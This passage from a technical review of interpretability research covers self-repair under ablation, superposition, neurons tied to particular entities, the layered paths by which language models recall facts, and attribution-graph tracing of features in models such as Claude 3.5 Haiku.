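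### Self-repair

When researchers remove one part of a model, later parts often compensate, which is called self-repair or the hydra effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output from other prompts, then compared the direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is the change if every other part keeps its original output, and the total effect is the change when later layers can respond.

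At middle layers, self-repair restored about 70% of the lost logit. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units and that some earlier researchers had blamed for the effect.

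Later layers can distort a removal score by responding to the removal. In a simplified example with invented numbers, attention layer A contributes 3 to the logit of "German", and two later layers change their outputs when A is removed.

| Part | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention layer B | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Late MLP layer | −1.0 | −0.3 |
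| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Logit of "German" | 8.0 | 7.1 |

Removing A directly lowers the logit by 3.0, but B's contribution then rises by 1.4 and the MLP layer's by 0.7. The logit therefore falls by only 0.9, and a removal score makes A look less than a third as important as its direct contribution. B's importance is also easy to miss. If nothing responds to B's removal, removing it alone lowers the logit by 1.0. Removing A and B together lowers it by 3.3 if the MLP layer stays at −0.3, well above the 1.9 total of the two separate scores.

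*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Removing all three reduces the margin between the right and wrong names from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

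Gong and colleagues also proved that some backups are undetectable by any score that examines one part at a time in the intact model, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant part. They instead measure each head's removal effect with the main heads present and again without them, and look for an increase. This separated the backup heads from the others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher must already know the main heads. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an area of about 0.40, which is no better than chance.

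Some apparent repair may come from parts that were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. They identified one or two main neurons in each model and varied the strength of the signal from those neurons, λ. A value of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later part to the verdict then followed a nearly straight line:

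contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when λ is 0. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the part contributes −1.0 in the normal model and 0.5 when the main signal is gone. The part responds to the signal in the same way in both cases, although the change can look like a backup switching on. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not apply elsewhere, because they selected parts linked to words for truth and falsity.

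*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights are only part of the explanation. When the study blocked only the direct input from the removed heads, heads that suppress copied words responded, but the selected backup heads hardly did. The backups responded only when the heads were removed completely, so they probably react to wider changes in the computation.

Self-repair also makes the 29% fall in BERT hard to interpret on its own. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing knowledge neurons, or those neurons may have contributed only modestly.

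### What a successful edit shows

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and showing that the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined this reasoning using truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a single fact. An earlier method had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads usually had little effect, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was localized in the chosen heads.

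Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but so did random sets of 16 heads. Five of 24 single heads picked at random also matched the whole-model result. The original difference between the chosen and random heads had come largely from the weakness of the edit. Because a trained edit can add new information, its success shows that a location can control the behaviour but doesn't show that the behaviour was stored there.

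Some attempts to locate facts have led to precise edits. Dai and colleagues rewrote the vectors of about four knowledge neurons per fact, and the new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. Rewriting the same number of random neurons never succeeded. But the method did poorly on GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues found that it put the new answer ahead of the old one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

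ROME did much better in the same comparison. It made the new answer more likely than the original in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer remained more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, close to the 78.1% before editing. Edits aimed at earlier or later tokens carried over less well to new wordings or disturbed other facts more. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped show that the subject's last token is important. But the comparison used the same type of edit at every position, so a better type might still work at another position.

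ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the city that follows "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the landmark that follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Meng and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two directions separately, so even a reliable edit may change only one of the ways a model expresses a fact.

The true/false experiments localise more precisely. When Ahmad and colleagues set the one or two main neurons to the activations they would have had for the opposite statement, the margin between "true" and "false" shrank by 53% to 57% in all four models. This is good evidence that the verdict depends heavily on those neurons, but the knowledge needed to judge a statement about Merkel's mother tongue could still be stored elsewhere.

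## How widely a fact is spread inside the model

A search for the neurons or layers that hold a fact assumes that the fact occupies a fairly small part of the network. A model could instead spread the fact over many neurons in one layer, over several layers, or both, and a single neuron's score would then explain little. Hochman and colleagues seem to disagree with *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* about how widely models spread facts.

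### Three features in two dimensions

A layer can spread features over its neurons through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give an example with three features in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

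| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks German | 1 | 0 |
| Speaks Polish | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Speaks Italian | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later layer can multiply the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, add the products and replace a negative result with zero. When only "speaks Polish" is active, this gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for Polish and −0.5 for each of the others, which becomes 0. Two neurons can therefore store three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time. If German and Polish are both active, the result for each is 0.5. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as when none is active.

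Zeroing one of the neurons affects several features. The next table shows how strongly each feature reads when it is the only active one.

| Feature | Both neurons working | Neuron 1 at zero | Neuron 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks German | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Speaks Polish | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Speaks Italian | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 1 erases German and leaves the other two languages at 0.75 of their strength. A removal test would find an effect on all three languages, so the neuron looks important but not specific to any of them. Zeroing neuron 2 makes Polish and Italian indistinguishable, because the only activation left for either is −0.5 in neuron 1.

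These scores depend on how the features line up with the neurons. If the whole triangle turns by 15 degrees, zeroing neuron 1 leaves the three features at 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93, even though they overlap exactly as before. Shi and colleagues also warn that a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. Two perpendicular features turned by 45 degrees will each activate both neurons without interfering with each other, so a neuron that responds to unrelated facts is not proof of superposition.

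### More facts than neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

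Rare features seldom occur together, so overlap does the network little harm. If each of the three languages in the example is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active together only about 0.03% of the time. Overlaps are also much smaller in large networks. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the triangle.

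Facts about particular people are rare in this sense, but there are many of them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Knowledge Microscope* that Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers of 9,216 MLP neurons, or about 240,000, but learned from roughly 2 trillion tokens. Nobody has counted the facts it retained. If there are more than 240,000, there aren't enough neurons for each fact to have its own, so some neurons must be involved in more than one.

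Superposition doesn't make storage unlimited, because a model has to compute an answer as well as represent it. To recall Merkel's mother tongue, for example, it must respond to a combination of a name and a relation. Shi and colleagues describe a bound for a simpler task, detecting pairs of features that are both active. A layer with m dimensions can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with m, but a network of fixed depth and width m that must be able to learn any list of pairs can handle only about m²/log m pairs. The number of weights also grows with m², so for this task the limit comes from the weights more than from the neurons. A network built for one particular list could handle more pairs.

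Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their small networks resemble real ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found an example of superposition in Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Three neurons in one layer respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" from the other word combinations almost perfectly. The researchers note that phrases suit superposition because only one phrase of a given length can end at any token. The same is presumably true of names, though this example concerns recognising a phrase rather than recalling a fact.

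### Paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues measured how many layers have to process a name before the model can give a fact about it. They used 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B did. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their procedure has three steps:

1. Copy the hidden states of "Angela Merkel" after one layer into all later layers, so that nothing processes the name further. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the search.
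2. Run the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for which the model answers "English", and save the hidden states.
3. Start from the initial vectors of "Angela Merkel" and jump ahead as many layers as possible. The skipped layers receive the states from the Bill Gates run. If the answer is still "German", keep the jump and repeat from the new layer.

Hochman and colleagues call the remaining layers a minimal path, meaning that the model needs every layer on it, though a shorter path may exist. To look for an alternative, they repeated the search without the limit from the first step, so the path could end later.

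| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average steps in the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

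Hochman and colleagues emphasise that the paths skip layers, but this is much truer of Qwen than of Llama. The number of steps includes the initial vectors, so an average Llama path has about five layers. Layer numbers start at 0, so these are nearly all the layers up to the point where the path ends. Two thirds of Llama's paths skip no layers, and its typical path is roughly a short run of early layers.

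The main finding, that one layer is rarely enough, holds for both models. The final state on the path wasn't always enough either. When the researchers supplied only that state to the later layers and gave all earlier layers the Bill Gates states, Llama answered correctly for 55.5% of facts and Qwen for 44.0%. For the remaining facts, later tokens also had to read the name's hidden states from earlier on the path.

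Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A layer may be necessary because it combines "Angela" and "Merkel" into one name, or because it converts information into a form that later layers can use. They list such roles themselves, and the patching doesn't distinguish them from storage. Each layer also contains thousands of neurons, so the length of a path doesn't show how widely a fact is spread within a layer. Some of the answers may also be guesses based on the sound of a name, in which case the path traces a shortcut rather than a stored fact.

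### Spare paths and whether the model uses them

The alternative paths suggest considerable redundancy. When Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a main path to the end of an alternative one, the model still gave the right answer for about a third of the prompts. Removing one layer at a time can therefore miss a layer that contributes to the answer, just as leave-one-out misses duplicate passages in a prompt.

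The search limits what these results show. It is greedy, meaning it takes the longest possible jump at each step and never goes back to try another. It can therefore miss paths, and Hochman and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound. Also, an alternative path only has to differ from the main path, so the two may share layers.

Long jumps also favour late layers. In a variation, the researchers gave the skipped layers the most recent Merkel state instead of the Bill Gates states. The average end of Llama's alternative paths then moved from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73, but the number of steps hardly changed. So the number of processing steps seems fairly stable for the model, while their depth depends partly on the test.

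Hochman and colleagues also doubt whether models use the alternatives in ordinary runs. They found the alternatives by feeding another person's data to much of the network, which never happens when a user asks a question. The deeper layers may also contribute in ordinary runs, or their ability to recover the answer may just be left over from training. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts visibly change their output after another part is removed.

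### Neurons tied to one person or place

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* argues for much smaller locations. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person. The paper looks for entity cells, MLP neurons that respond selectively to one person, place or other entity.

The researchers chose 200 popular entities and wrote prompts about different attributes of each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". This differs from the search for knowledge neurons, which used several wordings of a single fact. They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, scaled the activations using 399 generic prompts, and gave each neuron a score:

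stability = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

A neuron scored highly if the entity's name activated it strongly regardless of what the prompt asked about. The top-scoring neuron became the candidate for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

To test whether a candidate neuron matters, the researchers multiplied its activation by numbers as low as −3. Doing this to the Obama neuron reduced a measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this suppression test. The test is harsher than removing the neuron, because a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's usual output and triples it. Passing shows that the neuron has a strong and selective influence, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't answer without the neuron.

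In the activation test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden state at "X" to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to a value based on its activation for the missing entity. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the five most probable. With the name present, the model had answered 109 questions correctly by this standard. Setting the missing entity's neuron recovered 63.3% of those answers, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for another entity's neuron.

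One neuron recovered about 69 answers and each control recovered two. The 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. The choice of strength alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, but a neuron set to many times its usual strength may not act as it does in an ordinary run.

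Entity cells also seem to respond to more than spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. However, the published list includes three pairs that share a neuron: Japan and Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. The neuron shared by Madrid and the football club doesn't uniquely identify either of them. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the method reads activations at the last token, so some of these neurons may respond partly to the shared word.

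The results were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Candidates that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, entities that also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in the best case, only 75 of 200 entities passed both tests, and in Llama only five did. The researchers report the clearest effects for popular entities, and they chose all 200 for their popularity. That choice may matter, because in the small networks studied by Elhage and colleagues, the most important features had separate dimensions, while the others overlapped or were dropped. By analogy, a language model might have a neuron devoted almost entirely to Barack Obama but represent a little-known politician across many neurons.

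### Who is meant and what is true of them

Entity cells and long paths can coexist, since a single early neuron could identify a person while several layers retrieve the facts about them. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* suggests this, describing the cells as neurons that "gate access to distributed factual circuits". If that is right, suppressing a Merkel neuron should damage recall of her language, birthplace and party together, even if the model stores those facts in different places.

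The positions of the neurons and paths are compatible with this account. Most entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 5, and the average main path ends at layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen3. For the Merkel prompt, an early neuron might mark the subject as Merkel, and the next few layers might add "German-speaking" to the hidden state. This sequence is an inference because neither study traced a connection from an entity cell to a path.

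Part of the apparent conflict may also come from the choice of models. Hochman and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence for entity cells is strongest. Both studies used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where that evidence was weaker. In Llama, only five entities passed both tests, so the two studies' results hardly conflict there.

Hochman and colleagues inserted hidden states from each path into a different prompt to see whether the model could write out the entity's full name. This worked for at least one point on only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen3's. One might expect higher figures if recall always began by establishing an identity. But a hidden state could be enough to select Merkel's facts without containing the information needed to spell "Angela Merkel", and the test may miss identities held in another form. A more direct test would be to suppress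 an entity cell and check whether the main and alternative paths both fail.

### Features and neurons as units for facts

If neurons overlap as in the triangle, feature directions should describe facts better than neurons do. Researchers estimate these directions with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. Transcoders apply a similar idea to an MLP layer's computation.

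Chen and colleagues compared such features with neurons on factual prompts in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They removed the units most associated with each fact and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer:

fall = (P before − P after) / P before

Removing features of the hidden state after the MLP layer caused a fall of about 0.85, roughly 1.9 times the fall from removing neurons. Removing only the strongest feature caused a fall of about 0.6, around three times the fall from removing only the strongest neuron. The features were also easier to describe. When a language model predicted each unit's activations, the average correlation with the real activations was about 0.6 for features, about four times the figure for neurons.

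The comparison favours features somewhat. The hidden state after a layer includes everything earlier layers have added, so removing a feature there can remove more than one layer's contribution. Features taken from the MLP activations are a fairer match for neurons, and their effect was only about 10% smaller. The method also replaces the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors may account for some of the fall.

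An editing test supports the claim that features are more specific than neurons. Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up person's social security number, and then erased them by setting selected weights to zero. When they used features to choose the weights, the models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with about 20% when they used neurons. The erasure also carried over to about 70% of reworded questions with features, compared with 25% with neurons.

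Chen and colleagues tested how selective the features were by grouping facts by relation. They considered a test on individual facts unreliable, because each fact activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance. As they increased the share of inputs from five chosen relations, activation of the associated features rose steadily, while neurons were active even when that share was zero. A feature that passes this test might stand for a relation such as "employer" and not for any one person's employer, so the result doesn't mean there is one feature per fact.

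Newer work has narrowed the gap between neurons and autoencoder features for other tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, for example "are" after "The parents". About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, so neurons gave as sparse an explanation as autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP layer's output instead of the activations of the neurons inside it, which made the necessary set about 100 times larger. Noisy scores from Integrated Gradients accounted for the rest of the gap.

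Chen and colleagues did use the neurons inside the layer, so only the scoring method could have put neurons at a similar disadvantage in their tests. Nobody seems to have repeated their factual comparison with the newer scores, but Arora and colleagues report one result closer to factual recall. They used questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as naming the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

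Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. When the researchers kept only these six and four neurons that are almost always active, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the probability changed by 0.08.

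Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which several neurons push towards the same result.

Such groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The examples mostly involve grammar, formatting, fixed phrases and arithmetic. This could mean that models have dedicated neurons for frequent operations and spread rare facts across more neurons, as the theory of superposition would suggest. But the method is also likely to miss facts about people. It scores neurons only at the last token of a prompt, while much of the recall about Merkel seems to happen at her name. It also keeps only pairs of neurons that occur together in at least five prompts.

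### Spread and model size

The evidence on whether larger models spread facts more widely is thin and mixed. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe used between one and 256 neurons to detect a property of the text. Across more than 100 properties, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models on average, and facts such as a person's occupation followed this trend. The number needed for parts of speech hardly changed. Other properties may split as models grow. For example, one neuron for words in capitals could give way to separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting, so a probe for capitals would need more neurons.

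A model may rely on more or fewer neurons than a probe needs. Gurnee and colleagues also disabled single neurons that respond to French text. This increased the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Recognizing French is different from recalling a fact, but the result shows that a large model can have a neuron that clearly indicates a property without relying much on that neuron.

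*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found that switching off a single attention head in Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters reduced scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests almost to chance, while general language ability survived. The study found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model, which also points towards wider spread in larger models. However, the paper suggests that these heads handle the multiple-choice format, so their absence from the larger model may have little to do with how the models store facts.

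A larger model has more neurons, but it also learns more facts, so each neuron may still be involved in just as many of them. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references. Recall improved with model size and with how often a topic appears in training data, and the gains from size were mainly on rarer topics. The paper's formula, which draws on the idea of superposition, explained about 60% of the variation among 16 of the models. Some of the 38 models were closed, but the study looked only at the models' answers, which don't show how widely knowledge is spread inside a model.

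Shi and colleagues describe more indirect evidence that superposition persists as models grow. In a toy model with strong superposition, the error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width. Measurements on openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the toy model's value of 1. However, the analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the matrix that produces the logits, and other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

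None of this work tested frontier models. The experiments on computation paths, entity cells and factual features used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and their results don't establish how widely a fact is spread inside the largest models. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers can't patch their layers or suppress their neurons.

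## Tracing computation through learned features

Anthropic develops the closed Claude models, so its researchers can examine them layer by layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this access in *Circuit Tracing* to develop attribution graphs, which map how tokens and internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. For the Merkel prompt, a graph might show whether "German" came through a feature for Merkel or one for German-sounding names.

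### Replacing the MLP layers with features

The method starts with a transcoder, a trained stand-in for an MLP layer. It takes the hidden state x that enters the layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output:

activation = JumpReLU(encoder · x)

predicted output = sum over features of activation × decoder

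JumpReLU leaves numbers above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty for active features, so nearly all features are zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in October 2024, they trained one with 30 million features and 235 active per token. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

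They then build and test a graph in seven steps:

1. Replace every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's prediction. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors (which rescale the hidden states) at the values from that run.
3. Add an error node wherever the prediction differs from the true MLP output. The node supplies the missing difference as a fixed vector.
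4. Calculate the edges between tokens, active features, error nodes and likely next tokens.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the third step, the adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This doesn't show that the two models compute the output in the same way, because the error nodes would make up the difference even if the transcoder were very bad.

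### One edge in numbers

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by its linear weight to the target:

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a connection weight of 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 to that feature's input. The connection weight combines the "Texas" feature's decoder vector, the fixed paths between the two features and the "say Austin" feature's encoder vector. If the only path runs through an attention head that gives the "Texas" feature's position an attention weight of 0.5, and the connection weight would be 0.6 with full attention, then the connection weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

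Suppose "say Austin" receives 0.6 from "Texas", 0.5 from a "capital" feature and −0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 it is active. The input would fall below the threshold without either feature, to 0.3 without "Texas" or 0.4 without "capital", so "say Austin" needs both. The edges into each feature add up exactly to its input, but the thresholds let a graph represent combinations that a single sum over words can't.

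Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so they add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along every path to the output and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Because the calculation ignores signs, it can keep nodes that lower the answer's logit as well as nodes that raise it.

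### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to the answer, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

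The researchers tested this by inhibiting groups of features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had identified from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced that answer, so the model can evidently use its internal representation of a state to find that state's capital.

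A word-level method might assign high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it can't score "Texas" because that word isn't in the prompt. The graph also shows the model using stored knowledge, because the link between Texas and Austin appears as a positive weight between features.

An attribution graph built with a cross-layer transcoder doesn't show which layers hold the link between Copenhagen and Denmark. For a prompt that leads from Copenhagen to Denmark, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed those features into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides any repeated processing of a name, which Hochman and colleagues tried to measure.

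### How closely the graphs match the model

The hardest test runs the replacement model without error nodes or frozen attention, so an error in one layer can disrupt all the layers after it. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so very easy tokens don't inflate the figure.

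Error nodes measure how much of a particular graph is unexplained. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, 37% could be traced this way for the same prompt.

The researchers tested the graphs for 20 prompts by removing each feature in them, one at a time, and measuring the effect on other features. The influences shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When the researchers made the same changes in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The two models diverged much more over later layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

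Some of this agreement is built into the test. The researchers hold attention fixed and clamp the MLP outputs over a range of layers, which nearly guarantees that direct effects match the graph. If feature A activates B and B activates C, inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically. Only the changes in C and in the model's answer can contradict the graph. In the case studies, they also often set features to negative multiples of their normal values and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

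Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective estimate, and the published cases are the successes. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What a graph leaves out

Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words, which may be one of the main things a reader wants to understand. For example, when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

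Graphs also show only active features, but a feature can matter because it has been suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this requires some idea of what to compare.

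Sometimes the important computation is inside the error nodes. In one case, a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and irregular capitals, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

The nodes also depend on how the transcoder was trained. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features were also more specific in larger transcoders. Transcoders of different sizes can therefore give different graphs for the same computation.

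Each graph covers one prompt. The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, but many large ones connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Filtering the weights by how often features occur together makes the remaining weights easier to read, but it can miss cases where one feature always suppresses another.

People then have to label the features. In two-digit addition, the researchers could check a feature on every possible problem, and they found that they had mislabelled several. One responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had taken it for a feature for any sum ending in 5. A similar mistake about a vaguer concept, such as a harmful request, would be harder to catch.

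### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the attention problem. A head's queries and keys both come from hidden states, which a sparse autoencoder can rewrite as sums of features. The head's score for two positions, before softmax, then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ over s, t of a(s) · b(t) · M(s, t) + terms for biases and errors

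Here a(s) is the activation of feature s at the position that attends, b(t) is the activation of feature t at the position it attends to, and M(s, t) is a weight determined by the head. If the activations are 2.0 and 1.5 and M is 0.4, the pair adds 1.2 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 pairs.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. The number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they use features of the hidden state at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, which makes them more specific to the prompt.

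For the Aunt Sally prompt, the method shows that some heads first mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on 1945, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes obscured part of how the model identified 1945 as correct, the step that depends most on stored knowledge.

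Another case suggests that attention heads can use stored knowledge directly. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes". The researchers found that some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others do so when it doesn't, though they had expected the model to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question. Swapping "yellow" features for "red" ones in the heads' queries changed the answer to "No". At least some knowledge about bananas therefore seems to affect where heads attend, so the view that MLP layers supply facts and attention only moves them may be too simple.

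The method still explains scores, not the final attention weights, and a head may attend to one word mainly because another word's score is low. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions at other positions, but must look for the important ones by hand.

### Open tools and automatic grouping

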